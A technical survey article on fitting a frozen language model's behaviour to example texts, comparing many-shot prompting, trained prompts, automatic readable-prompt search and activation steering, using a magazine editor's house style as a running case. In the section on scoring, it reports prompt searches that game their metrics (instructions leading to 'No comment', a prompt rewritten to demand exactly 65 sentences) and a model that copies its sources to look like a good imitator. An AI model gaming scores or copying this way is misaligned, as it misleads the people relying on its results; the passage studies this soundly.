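# Prompts optimized to match examples, and how they compare with activation steering

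## Fitting a model's behavior to examples without changing its weights

Fitting a prompt to examples means choosing a language model's input so that its output resembles a given set of texts. It is useful when a behavior is easier to show than to describe. For example, an editor who wants a language model to write in a magazine's house style might have 50 texts in that style. The staff recognize the style at once, but nobody can describe it well enough for a newcomer to reproduce it. The style is an example-defined target, meaning that it is specified by sample outputs without an adequate description. Each of the 50 texts is an exemplar.

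*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups methods of adapting a trained model by whether they change the weights, the input, or the activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes while it runs. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set. Full fine-tuning changes them and produces a separate model to store and run. If the weights stay frozen, everyone can use the same model, and the adaptation is a small file. For an 11-billion-parameter model studied in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), a fitted prompt five positions long contains 20,480 numbers.

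### What the model computes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table with one embedding per vocabulary entry. This table is part of the frozen weights. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, each embedding has 2,560 numbers.

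The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-4B. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

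The first term, attention, brings in information from position $i$ and the positions before it. The second is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Both halves of the update make it possible to change the model's behavior without changing its weights. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so anything at the start of the input can influence all the text that follows. And because each layer adds its output to the stream, someone can also add a vector between layers, which the remaining layers will process along with the rest of the stream.

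### One objective, several kinds of control

The model assigns a probability to any text, including the editor's. Write $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for the exemplar that should answer it, $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $c$ for whatever the editor is free to choose. Fitting then means solving

$$\min_{c} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, c).$$

The term $-\log p$ is close to zero when the model gives the exemplar a probability near one, and it grows as the exemplar becomes less probable. For a whole text, it is the sum of the losses on each token, predicted from the tokens before it. A control that raises a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers the loss at that token by about 0.22. If it does this at every token of a 400-token article, the total loss falls by about 89.

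The formula requires inputs as well as outputs, but the editor has only outputs. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They wanted a frozen Qwen3-4B to write abstracts in the style of particular scientists, given three sample abstracts by each. They had a language model reduce every paper to bullet points under four headings (context, methodology, results, conclusion) and used this outline as $x$. An outline carries little of the author's style, so the style has to come from the control. The editor could outline the 50 texts in the same way and use the outlines as inputs.

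The control can be text placed before the input. Lester and colleagues model the probability of the output given $[P; X]$, a prompt $P$ followed by the input $X$, and look for the $P$ that makes the correct output most likely. Every token of $P$ must come from the vocabulary, so the search is discrete, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. A prompt made of ordinary tokens is called a hard prompt, and the one found may be a readable instruction or a string that makes no sense to anyone. The editor can also skip the search and paste the exemplars into the prompt, which is many-shot prompting.

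A prompt can also be made of trained vectors that need not match any token, in which case it is called a soft prompt. Because the numbers in these vectors vary continuously, they can be trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how a small change in each number would affect the loss and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Activation steering leaves the input alone and changes the model's internal vectors while it runs, usually by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction derived from examples, to the residual stream.

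All of these are candidates for the same $c$, so the editor can fit each of them to the same 50 texts and the same frozen model. We can then ask whether a fitted prompt does as well as a steering vector, and what is lost when the best prompt is unreadable. A colleague can check a written style guide, correct a line in it or object to it, but can't do any of this with a few thousand trained numbers.

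The editor wants a low loss on the 50 texts only as a means to getting a good fifty-first. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested how much text one vector can hold. They trained a separate vector of at most 768 numbers for each sentence, to make a frozen GPT-2, an early and small model, produce that sentence. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of the model's 12, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly. They argue that the vectors draw on what the model knows and do more than store the text. Even so, a vector with that much capacity could fit a handful of examples by reproducing their phrases. Testing only on examples kept out of the fitting would show whether this has happened.

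### Steering vectors from averages

The usual way to get a steering vector involves no optimization. Run the model over the target texts $D_+$ and over some contrast texts $D_-$, record the activation $h(y)$ at a chosen layer for each text, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{y \in D_+} h(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h(y).$$

A text produces activations at every token, and papers differ on which they use to compute a difference-in-means vector. Popp and colleagues average over all the tokens of an abstract. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the final token of each input. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses pairs of multiple-choice answers to a shared prompt as examples, and records activations at the answer letter.

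To steer, add the vector to the residual stream at that layer as the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The steering coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose activations are two-dimensional and average $(3, 1)$ on the target texts and $(1, 1)$ on the contrast texts. Then $v = (2, 0)$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ an activation of $(0.5, 2)$ becomes $(1.5, 2)$. The second coordinate does not change because it is the same in both averages.

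The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, so the choice of contrast texts determines what $v$ represents. If the editor contrasts the magazine's articles with those of a magazine that covers different subjects, the vector will contain subject matter. Popp and colleagues avoid this by having the frozen model write a neutral abstract from the outline of the same paper. Both abstracts then have the same topic, and the vector points from the model's default style to the author's. On their validation set, a classifier attributed 36% of abstracts to the right author with this method, compared with 34% for an older method that contrasts one style with an inventory of others. With 203 authors and one abstract each, the difference is about four abstracts.

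Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, build contrasts from the exemplar itself. For each of several stylistic dimensions, such as tone or figurative language, a model writes four paraphrases that try to reverse that dimension while keeping the meaning. This gives one direction per dimension, and a further step merges the directions. The procedure isolates tone and vocabulary reliably but gives noisier paraphrases for structure and perspective, where changing one aspect tends to change others. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the average over the whole dataset, a common fallback when no matched contrast exists.

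The averages do not determine which layer or coefficient to use. Too large a coefficient $\alpha$ makes the output incoherent. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, had a language model grade the outputs, and kept the setting with the strongest style among those that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They then repeated the search around that setting in steps of 0.1. The range that works can be narrow. Popp and colleagues added their difference-in-means vectors at layers 18 to 20, where each vector was roughly 30% as long as the activation it was added to. When they added vectors at all 36 layers, the share of correct attributions fell to 2.5%, probably because the displacements accumulated across layers.

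### Steering vectors from training

The difference-in-means calculation does not use the loss, so it does not test whether adding $v$ makes the exemplars more probable. The trained variant puts $v$ in the place of $c$ and minimizes the shared objective by gradient descent. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) train such a vector to maximize the probability of the target responses while adding it at every token. Training needs no contrast texts, but it requires gradients through the whole model, whereas difference-in-means needs only recorded activations.

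Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that vectors steer poorly when the coefficient $\alpha$ is fixed at 1 and only $v$ is trained, even though the model receives only the product $\alpha v$. Methods that followed fixed-coefficient training varied the coefficient during training and then searched for the best value for each finished vector, which required hundreds of sampled responses per vector. Bao and colleagues train $\alpha$ and $v$ together. They derive from an analysis of very wide networks that the two learning rates should be roughly reciprocal, so a higher rate for $\alpha$ goes with a lower rate for $v$. They tune the settings once per layer of a model and reuse them for every new vector.

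Averaging and training can give quite different vectors from the same texts. Popp and colleagues compared their difference-in-means vectors with vectors from a trained network and found cosine similarities between −0.03 and −0.05, about what two unrelated directions would have. Yet the results on the test set differed by only one abstract. These findings don't show that a style has no single direction, because the network learned from many authors to predict a vector from three abstracts, and the researchers didn't train a separate vector for each author. They also ran no control to separate an author's style from a general shift toward human-sounding abstracts, so both kinds of vector may partly encode that shift.

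### Missing and withheld descriptions

Most experiments on fitting to examples start from a description. *AxBench* takes a list of concepts in plain English, has GPT-4o mini write responses that incorporate each concept, and trains on a set of 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The steering vector comes from the responses alone, but the description used to generate them is still available. Subbiah and colleagues wrote a definition for each of their 36 writing preferences, including emojis, rhyme and a formal tone, and generated the examples from the definitions. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, train the embedding of one invented word until asking for an answer described by that word produces the target behavior. For their *AxBench* concepts, they replaced the description with the new word in the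 prompt that had generated the examples.

In all these cases the experimenters withheld a description that existed, but the editor has no such description. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) has the same difference between its synthetic texts, which come with a style prompt to compare against, and its human-written texts, which don't.

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on answers that Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. This target can be defined in one sentence and tested by a program, but a writer can learn almost nothing from the definition about how to produce such an answer.

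A patient enough critic might be able to describe any style in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words for concepts that lack one, but grant that a long, cumbersome description may be possible for any concept. Tran and colleagues, however, hold that putting style into words flattens the fine patterns that make an author recognizable. The editor's practical problem is that nobody has yet written a description that works or knows how long one would have to be.

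Experiments that withhold the description used to generate the examples are likely to make readable prompts look more effective than they would be for the editor. If a sentence generated the examples, a readable prompt for the behavior certainly exists, and an automatic search has something to find. Examples that a language model wrote from a prompt also contain only what a prompt could get out of that model. The magazine's articles may contain habits that no instruction would bring out, so the editor can't be sure that a readable prompt for them exists.

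Scoring is also harder when there is no description for a judge to grade outputs against. Researchers need a stand-in, such as the classifier that Popp and colleagues trained to recognize authors. It identified the right author for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. But it also did so for 31.0% of the abstracts that the model had written with no information about the author, presumably because scientists tend to stay with the same subjects. Popp and colleagues therefore use their style scores only to rank methods, and warn against reading them as a measure of how well a model imitates anyone.

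## Putting the examples themselves in the prompt

The editor's simplest control is many-shot prompting, in which each of the 50 texts is pasted into the prompt after its own outline. Fitting a prompt to the same 50 texts is worth the effort only if the fitted prompt does better than this, or does as well with much less input.

### How exemplars change the output

Because the weights stay frozen, examples can influence the output only through attention. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how this happens for a simple task in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained up to 12 example sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model had to label a new sentence.

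Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The residual stream at each label token holds the label's identity, and about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match.

In prompts with six exemplars, Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept the original label. This divided the odds of the correct answer by about 18. The odds hardly changed when they used a different sentence of the same class, so almost nothing about the sentence except its class affected the answer. That suits a labeling task, but an editor needs the wording of the exemplars to affect the output. Gao and Gao did not study long-form writing, and an article has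 no label tokens where the model could store the relevant information.

### Exemplars as evidence

In the 2026 revision of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues describe the combined effect of examples and steering with one formula. They treat the model's answer as a choice between a target behavior and its default, where $p$ is the probability that the answer matches the target. By Bayes' rule, the log odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ after reading the examples equal the log odds beforehand plus the evidence from the examples.

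If every exemplar fits the target and contradicts the default, the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of exemplars $N$. In practice it grows more slowly, so the researchers raise $N$ to a power $\beta$ below 1:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{\beta} + a\alpha.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log odds, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient and $a$ measures how effective the steering vector is. The last term is based on the assumption that the model represents the target as a direction in its activations. If it does, moving a fixed distance along that direction changes the log odds by the same amount for every input. The researchers therefore interpret steering as a change to the prior.

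Suppose that $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $a=2$. These numbers are made up, but they show how exemplars and steering can substitute for each other.

| Exemplars | Target probability without steering | Target probability with $\alpha=1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Without steering, the target becomes as likely as the default at 36 exemplars, because $\sqrt{36}$ cancels the prior of $-6$. Steering with $\alpha=1$ adds 2 to the log odds, which reduces the number of exemplars needed to 16, and $\alpha=2$ reduces it to four. The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{\beta}$. It barely changes with the first few exemplars, then rises quickly and levels off near 100%.

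Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would make a given statement. The target answers expressed psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. Half of the target answers were "yes" and half "no", so a model could not match the persona by always agreeing. They varied the number of exemplars from 0 to 128, sampled 100 random sequences for each number, and combined the sequences with difference-in-means steering vectors at many strengths.

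The answers followed the predicted S-shaped curves, and steering shifted the curves left or right. Predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. But the researchers fitted the four constants separately for each persona, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula can predict how many exemplars a new persona will need. They also fitted averages over the 100 sequences, so the fit is weak evidence about any single prompt.

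The formula held about as well in two other small models and in Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few exemplars. It failed under very strong steering, where the answers approached an even split between "yes" and "no" even after many exemplars. The formula describes only behavior, so it doesn't show whether exemplars produce the same activations as a steering vector.

Yes/no answers are weak evidence about style. Each answer is a single token, and each exemplar counts either for the persona or against it. An article has hundreds of tokens, most of which could appear in any magazine, and it can match the house style in its opening but not in its ending, so a single probability can't describe how well it matches. The personas also have names, and a model that has read about narcissists may recognize one from a few answers and infer its other traits. The model may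 not already have a concept for the magazine's style. Bigelow and colleagues also chose these personas partly because the model learned them within 128 exemplars, so the tests favored targets that exemplars can convey.

### Where more exemplars stop helping

Agarwal and colleagues introduced many-shot in-context learning in 2024, when models had begun to accept very long inputs. According to *AdapShot* (2026), theirs was the first systematic study, and it found substantial gains from using hundreds of examples. Later results vary widely by task.

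Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 examples. Accuracy on classification tasks rose steadily with the number of examples. On reasoning problems, where the examples included worked solutions, models without special training in reasoning gave unstable results and often got worse, while reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B, for instance, solved 66% of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73% with 128.

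In other studies, the gains ended sooner. On the algebraic tasks in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), performance leveled off at around 10 examples and mostly declined beyond 50. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), translation into languages with little training data stopped improving after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, although the models could accept a million. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding examples first raised accuracy but eventually lowered it below the accuracy of a prompt with no examples.

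One likely cause is that exemplars share a limited amount of attention. Gao and Gao found that each head's total attention to the matching labels is roughly fixed, so every additional match reduces the share of the others. This could explain a plateau, but a decline needs a further cause, such as distraction by irrelevant exemplars or the general difficulty of long inputs.

Two findings are more encouraging for the editor. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), results on open-ended tasks tended to keep improving from 4 to 128 exemplars, probably because the longer answers in these tasks contain more to learn from. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer an altered rule of arithmetic. The rule is easy to state, but the models were given only exemplars of it, as they would be with the house style. A 7-billion-parameter model went from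 19% correct without exemplars to 29% with 8 and 35% with 64, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family hardly improved.

Tests on writing style show smaller gains from extra exemplars. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation close to the editor's. The researchers gave language models a summary of a text and five other texts by the same author, with no description of the style. They did this for 400 authors of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts, and checked whether a trained classifier placed the right author among its top five guesses. For emails written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the exemplars raised the classifier's success rate from 29% to 60%. For its blog posts, they raised the rate from 20% to 44%, compared with about 96% for posts the authors had written themselves. Going from two exemplars to ten made very little difference.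 The number that helps may also depend on the length of the output. In *PLUME* (2026), scores for personalized abstracts leveled off at three or four exemplars, while scores for paper titles peaked at one or two.

Many-shot prompting may therefore be a misleading name for the best version of this baseline. If five texts work as well as 50, a fitted prompt has to beat the five, which can be hard. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) generated headlines, paper titles and tweets for individual authors, and scored them by word overlap with the author's own text. With Qwen3-8B, five excerpts in the prompt scored 0.271 on average and trained prefix vectors scored 0.278, though the prefix did worse on two of the three tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the prefix scored clearly higher, at 0.267 compared with 0.198 for the excerpts. Word overlap depends on content as well as style,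 so these scores are only a rough measure of imitation.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers with graduate training compared short imitations of 50 well-known authors without knowing who or what had produced them. When the models worked from instructions and a few exemplars, the odds that these readers would judge the AI text closer to the author's style than a human imitation were 0.16. After fine-tuning on an author's complete works, the odds rose to 8.16. The prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may need less help. The experiment shows that prompting with a few exemplars produced much weaker imitations than one of these models could learn to write. But because fine-tuning used far more text than the prompts did, the experiment doesn't show how much better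 a prompt fitted to the same few exemplars would have been.

### Order and selection

The same exemplars can give different results in a different order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, built prompts with 8 to 28 exemplars and scored the answers of 15 models. Reordering the same exemplars changed accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points on average, and replacing them while keeping the order fixed changed it by 2.3 points. For tasks with open-ended answers, the choice of exemplars mattered considerably more than their order.

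Average accuracy doesn't show how much better some orders are than others, so Li and colleagues also searched for good orders. They tried up to 128 random orders and picked the one that did best on a separate set of labeled examples. Its accuracy on the test set was close to that of the best order for that set. About 250 labeled examples were enough to pick an order this way. But an order that worked well on one set of math problems did no better than an average order on another.

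The editor has only 50 texts and no exact way to score an article, so a search like this would use up examples and pick an order partly by chance. It would also turn the unoptimized baseline into an optimized prompt. An easier precaution is to run several random orders and report the spread, so that a comparison with another method doesn't depend on one order.

Adding more examples doesn't always make their order matter less. Chung and colleagues found that reordering the examples changed accuracy little on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks the effect grew with the number of examples. Both groups scored short, checkable answers, and neither measured how much order affects prose style.

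### Which feature the model picks up

Any set of examples is consistent with many descriptions. The magazine's articles may share a way of opening, but also a typical length and a few favorite subjects, and the prompt doesn't specify which of these the editor cares about. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested this with examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. GPT-3 models showed a strong bias toward sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation, which make up much of a house style. An added instruction or more informative labels could change the bias, but strong biases were hard to override.

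Some alignment researchers think steering works better than naive few-shot prompting when the intended feature doesn't stand out in the examples, though it is less clear how steering compares with a carefully developed prompt. This may be because a steering vector made with well-matched contrast texts captures even a faint habit, as long as it is consistent, whereas examples in a prompt have no such contrast. The editor could add one by pairing each article with a neutral version marked as a bad response, but a model may not make good use of such pairs without training on them.

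A model can copy the content of the exemplars as well as their style. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), models without instruction training completed a list of metaphors that began with three exemplars. When the exemplars compared life to a tide and love to a storm, the models' metaphors shifted toward nature. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) reports that unrelated details in a prompt influence the output in a similar way, and that the effect is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If an editor's exemplars are mostly about sailing, the model may use nautical images in an article about taxes.

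More varied exemplars should reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues instead chose exemplars on the same topic as the text to be written, expecting this to help. For emails, the share of texts with the right author among a classifier's top five guesses fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that a narrow set of exemplars shows too little of an author's range. However, a measure based on explicit stylistic features fell only from 72% to 70%. The classifier also uses subject matter to recognize authors, so some of the larger drop may have little to do with style.

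### The cost of a long prompt

If the editor's articles average 400 tokens, 50 of them add 20,000 tokens to every request, not counting the outlines, while a steering vector adds none. When the exemplars come first and never change, a server can process them once and reuse the stored results for later requests. Selecting or reordering exemplars for each new article interferes with this reuse, which is one of the problems *AdapShot* addresses.

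The editor can also replace the exemplars with a summary of what they teach. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), a summary of 250 to 400 exemplars did better on math and science questions than the exemplars themselves, with a much shorter input. It did no better than a prompt with a few exemplars. Such a summary is readable, but it would contain only the features of the house style that the model writing it managed to put into words.

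## Searching for a readable prompt that fits the examples

When a model condenses 50 articles into a style guide, the guide may not work. In readable prompt search, a language model writes several possible guides, a program tests them, and the results inform the next attempt. If the search succeeds, the editor gets a prompt that already works on the model they use and that colleagues can read and correct.

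### The general loop

Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, treat the many published methods as versions of one loop. For the editor, it would run as follows:

1. A language model, the proposer, reads some exemplars and writes several instructions that might produce them.
2. The model that will write the articles receives each instruction together with some outlines, and writes a draft from each outline.
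3. A scoring function gives each draft a number, for example by comparing it with the magazine's own article.
4. The search keeps the instructions with the best scores.
5. The proposer reads these instructions, often along with the drafts that failed, and writes new ones. The loop then returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version called APE. They gave InstructGPT, one of the first instruction-following models, five input-output pairs from a simple task, such as making nouns plural, and asked for the instruction behind them. By default they sampled 50 candidates and kept the one that led to the most correct answers. Over 24 tasks, the average score (leaving out the top and bottom quarters) was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for human-written instructions. Further rounds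 of rewriting helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from making many guesses and testing them.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that gives the proposer past instructions sorted from the lowest score to the highest, plus a few exemplars. The proposer then generates up to eight new instructions per step. For a benchmark of school math problems, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With this instruction, Google's PaLM 2-L answered 80.2% of the problems correctly, compared with 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction.

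### Reflection and selection in GEPA

OPRO's proposer receives scores for earlier instructions, but no explanation of why an instruction did badly. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give a model a record of what went wrong. Their method splits the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and starts with a simple prompt. In each round, GEPA picks one of the prompts found so far, runs it on a small batch from the feedback set, and records the model's reasoning and outputs. A feedback function returns a score for each output, with an explanation where one is available, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet criteria.

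Next, in the reflection step, a language model reads the prompt, the records and the explanations, works out which parts of the prompt led to the failures, and rewrites it. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score has gone up, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. In one task, the model had to search for a second document that it needed to answer a question. The starting prompt was a single sentence. The final prompt included an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and advice not to paraphrase the question.

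Researchers haven't settled what the reflecting model should read. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), showing it only failures raised accuracy on a math benchmark from 34.0% to 67.7%, but lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 3.1 points. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) adds successful outputs on similar inputs, so that the rewrite preserves what already works. The editor can contrast every failed draft with a real article that has the same outline.

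The selection step decides which prompt to rewrite next. If the search always takes the prompt with the best average score, it can use its whole budget trying to improve one good idea. GEPA finds the best prompt for each example in the selection set, then chooses among these prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each is best. The scores below are invented.

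| Prompt | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 25% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 50% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 25% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0% |

Prompt D has a higher average than A or C, but GEPA never picks it to develop, because B beats it on every text. Prompt A scores poorly overall but best on text 1, perhaps because it has a rule about openings that B lacks, so it may be worth developing. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average, which here is B. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA's way of picking prompts to develop raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always picking the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping a pool of the best four raised it by 5.1.

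Across six benchmarks, including math, fact checking and instruction following, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an earlier method that searches for instructions and exemplars together, reached 47.8 and 58.7 respectively. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, raised Qwen3-8B's average to only 48.9, but it beat GEPA on competition math. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, where a run is one attempt plus its scoring. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to score prompts on the selection set.

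These gains may not carry over to the editor's problem. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that revisions that help on one benchmark often fail on another. None of GEPA's six benchmarks involved imitating a set of texts. Also, if the editor splits 50 articles evenly, the selection step has only 25 scores per prompt.

### Scoring a draft when there is no right answer

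Many different articles could follow the house style equally well, so the editor has no single correct answer to check against, as there would be for a math problem. The editor therefore needs a substitute score, which could be the likelihood of the exemplars given the prompt, the output's similarity to them, or a judge's opinion. A prompt can score well on any of these without producing the style.

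Likelihood comes closest to the definition of fitting, since the search picks the instruction that makes the magazine's own articles most probable. Zhou and colleagues tried it on their 24 tasks and found that it predicted test accuracy less well than a count of correct answers did. For style, another problem is that an instruction listing the magazine's favorite topics makes the articles more probable without conveying any style, though the outlines reduce this advantage by supplying the subject. The model also predicts each token from the real text before it, so halfway through a 400-token article it already has 200 tokens in the house style to work from and may need little help from the instruction. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model would produce the style when it has to write the opening itself.

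Similarity measures avoid this problem because they apply to drafts the model wrote from scratch. They range from counts of shared words to classifiers that recognize an author, but a model can score well on them by copying. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much imitations overlapped with the texts the models were given. The authors' own texts overlapped with each other at 0.33, while Gemini 3 Pro's imitations overlapped with their sources at more than 0.90. The study attributes most of Gemini's apparent skill to reusing those sources. Telling the models not to copy made little difference to Gemini, but it reduced the number of exactly copied sentences from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro.

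The editor can check for copying separately from stylistic resemblance. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) averages the results of six authorship classifiers and also reports how much each output overlaps with the author's training texts. A prompt search needs both measures, because a search that rewards only resemblance may favor instructions that quote the examples.

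A judge, usually another language model, can consider qualities that no formula captures. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), one model compares the outputs of two prompts and explains which is better, and another model rewrites the losing prompt. The method needs written criteria but no correct answers. The editor could show the judge some of the magazine's articles and ask which draft is more like them, but this works only if the judge can tell. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, PrefPO without labels didn't improve with more examples, probably because the judge couldn't reliably pick the better output.

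Model judges also disagree with people. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model judge accepted or rejected short model-written reflections. Its decisions agreed with human reviews at a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Revising the judge's prompt raised kappa only to 0.55.

A search can find prompts that score well without doing what was intended. Zhou and colleagues used APE to find instructions that made answers more truthful, and some of the highest-scoring ones led the model to reply "No comment." Singhal and colleagues found that when a task asked for at least 50 sentences, the TextGrad method rewrote the prompt to demand exactly 65. A model used to detect such tricks flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either rate.

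Noise also contributes, because picking the highest-scoring of many prompts favors those that scored well by luck, a form of overfitting that *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes. Scoring with several independent measures should reduce these problems, since a trick that raises a judge's score may not raise a classifier's.

### Inferring a description from a person's texts

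*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to the preferences of individual writers. In its method, CIPHER, a model drafts a text, the user edits it, and the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits. For each new draft, CIPHER retrieves descriptions from similar situations, merges them if there are several, and adds the result to the prompt.

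GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds and edited the drafts to match hidden preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief." Compared with a model that learned nothing, CIPHER needed 31% less editing for summaries and 73% less for emails, while a model given the true preferences needed 86% and 94% less. For summaries, about half of CIPHER's descriptions were closer to the correct preference than to any of the four alternatives, compared with 20% for guessing.

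*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes PROSE, a method that works from finished texts and so comes closer to the editor's situation. A model writes its own version of a text from the current description of the user's preferences, compares it with the user's version, and revises the description to reduce the difference, up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into separate preferences, such as the use of emojis, and drops any that the user's other texts don't support. Repeated revision accounted for most of the improvement, and the final check added less than 2%.

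The same researchers built a benchmark called PLUME (not the 2026 paper of that name). GPT-4o plays each user and writes emails or summaries following a hidden list of preferences. The method under test receives up to five of these texts and generates its own. GPT-4o then rates how clearly the new texts show each preference, from −2 to 2.

| Information in the prompt | Average of four models | GPT-4o as the writer |
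|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Exemplars | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| PROSE's description and exemplars | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 | 1.83 |

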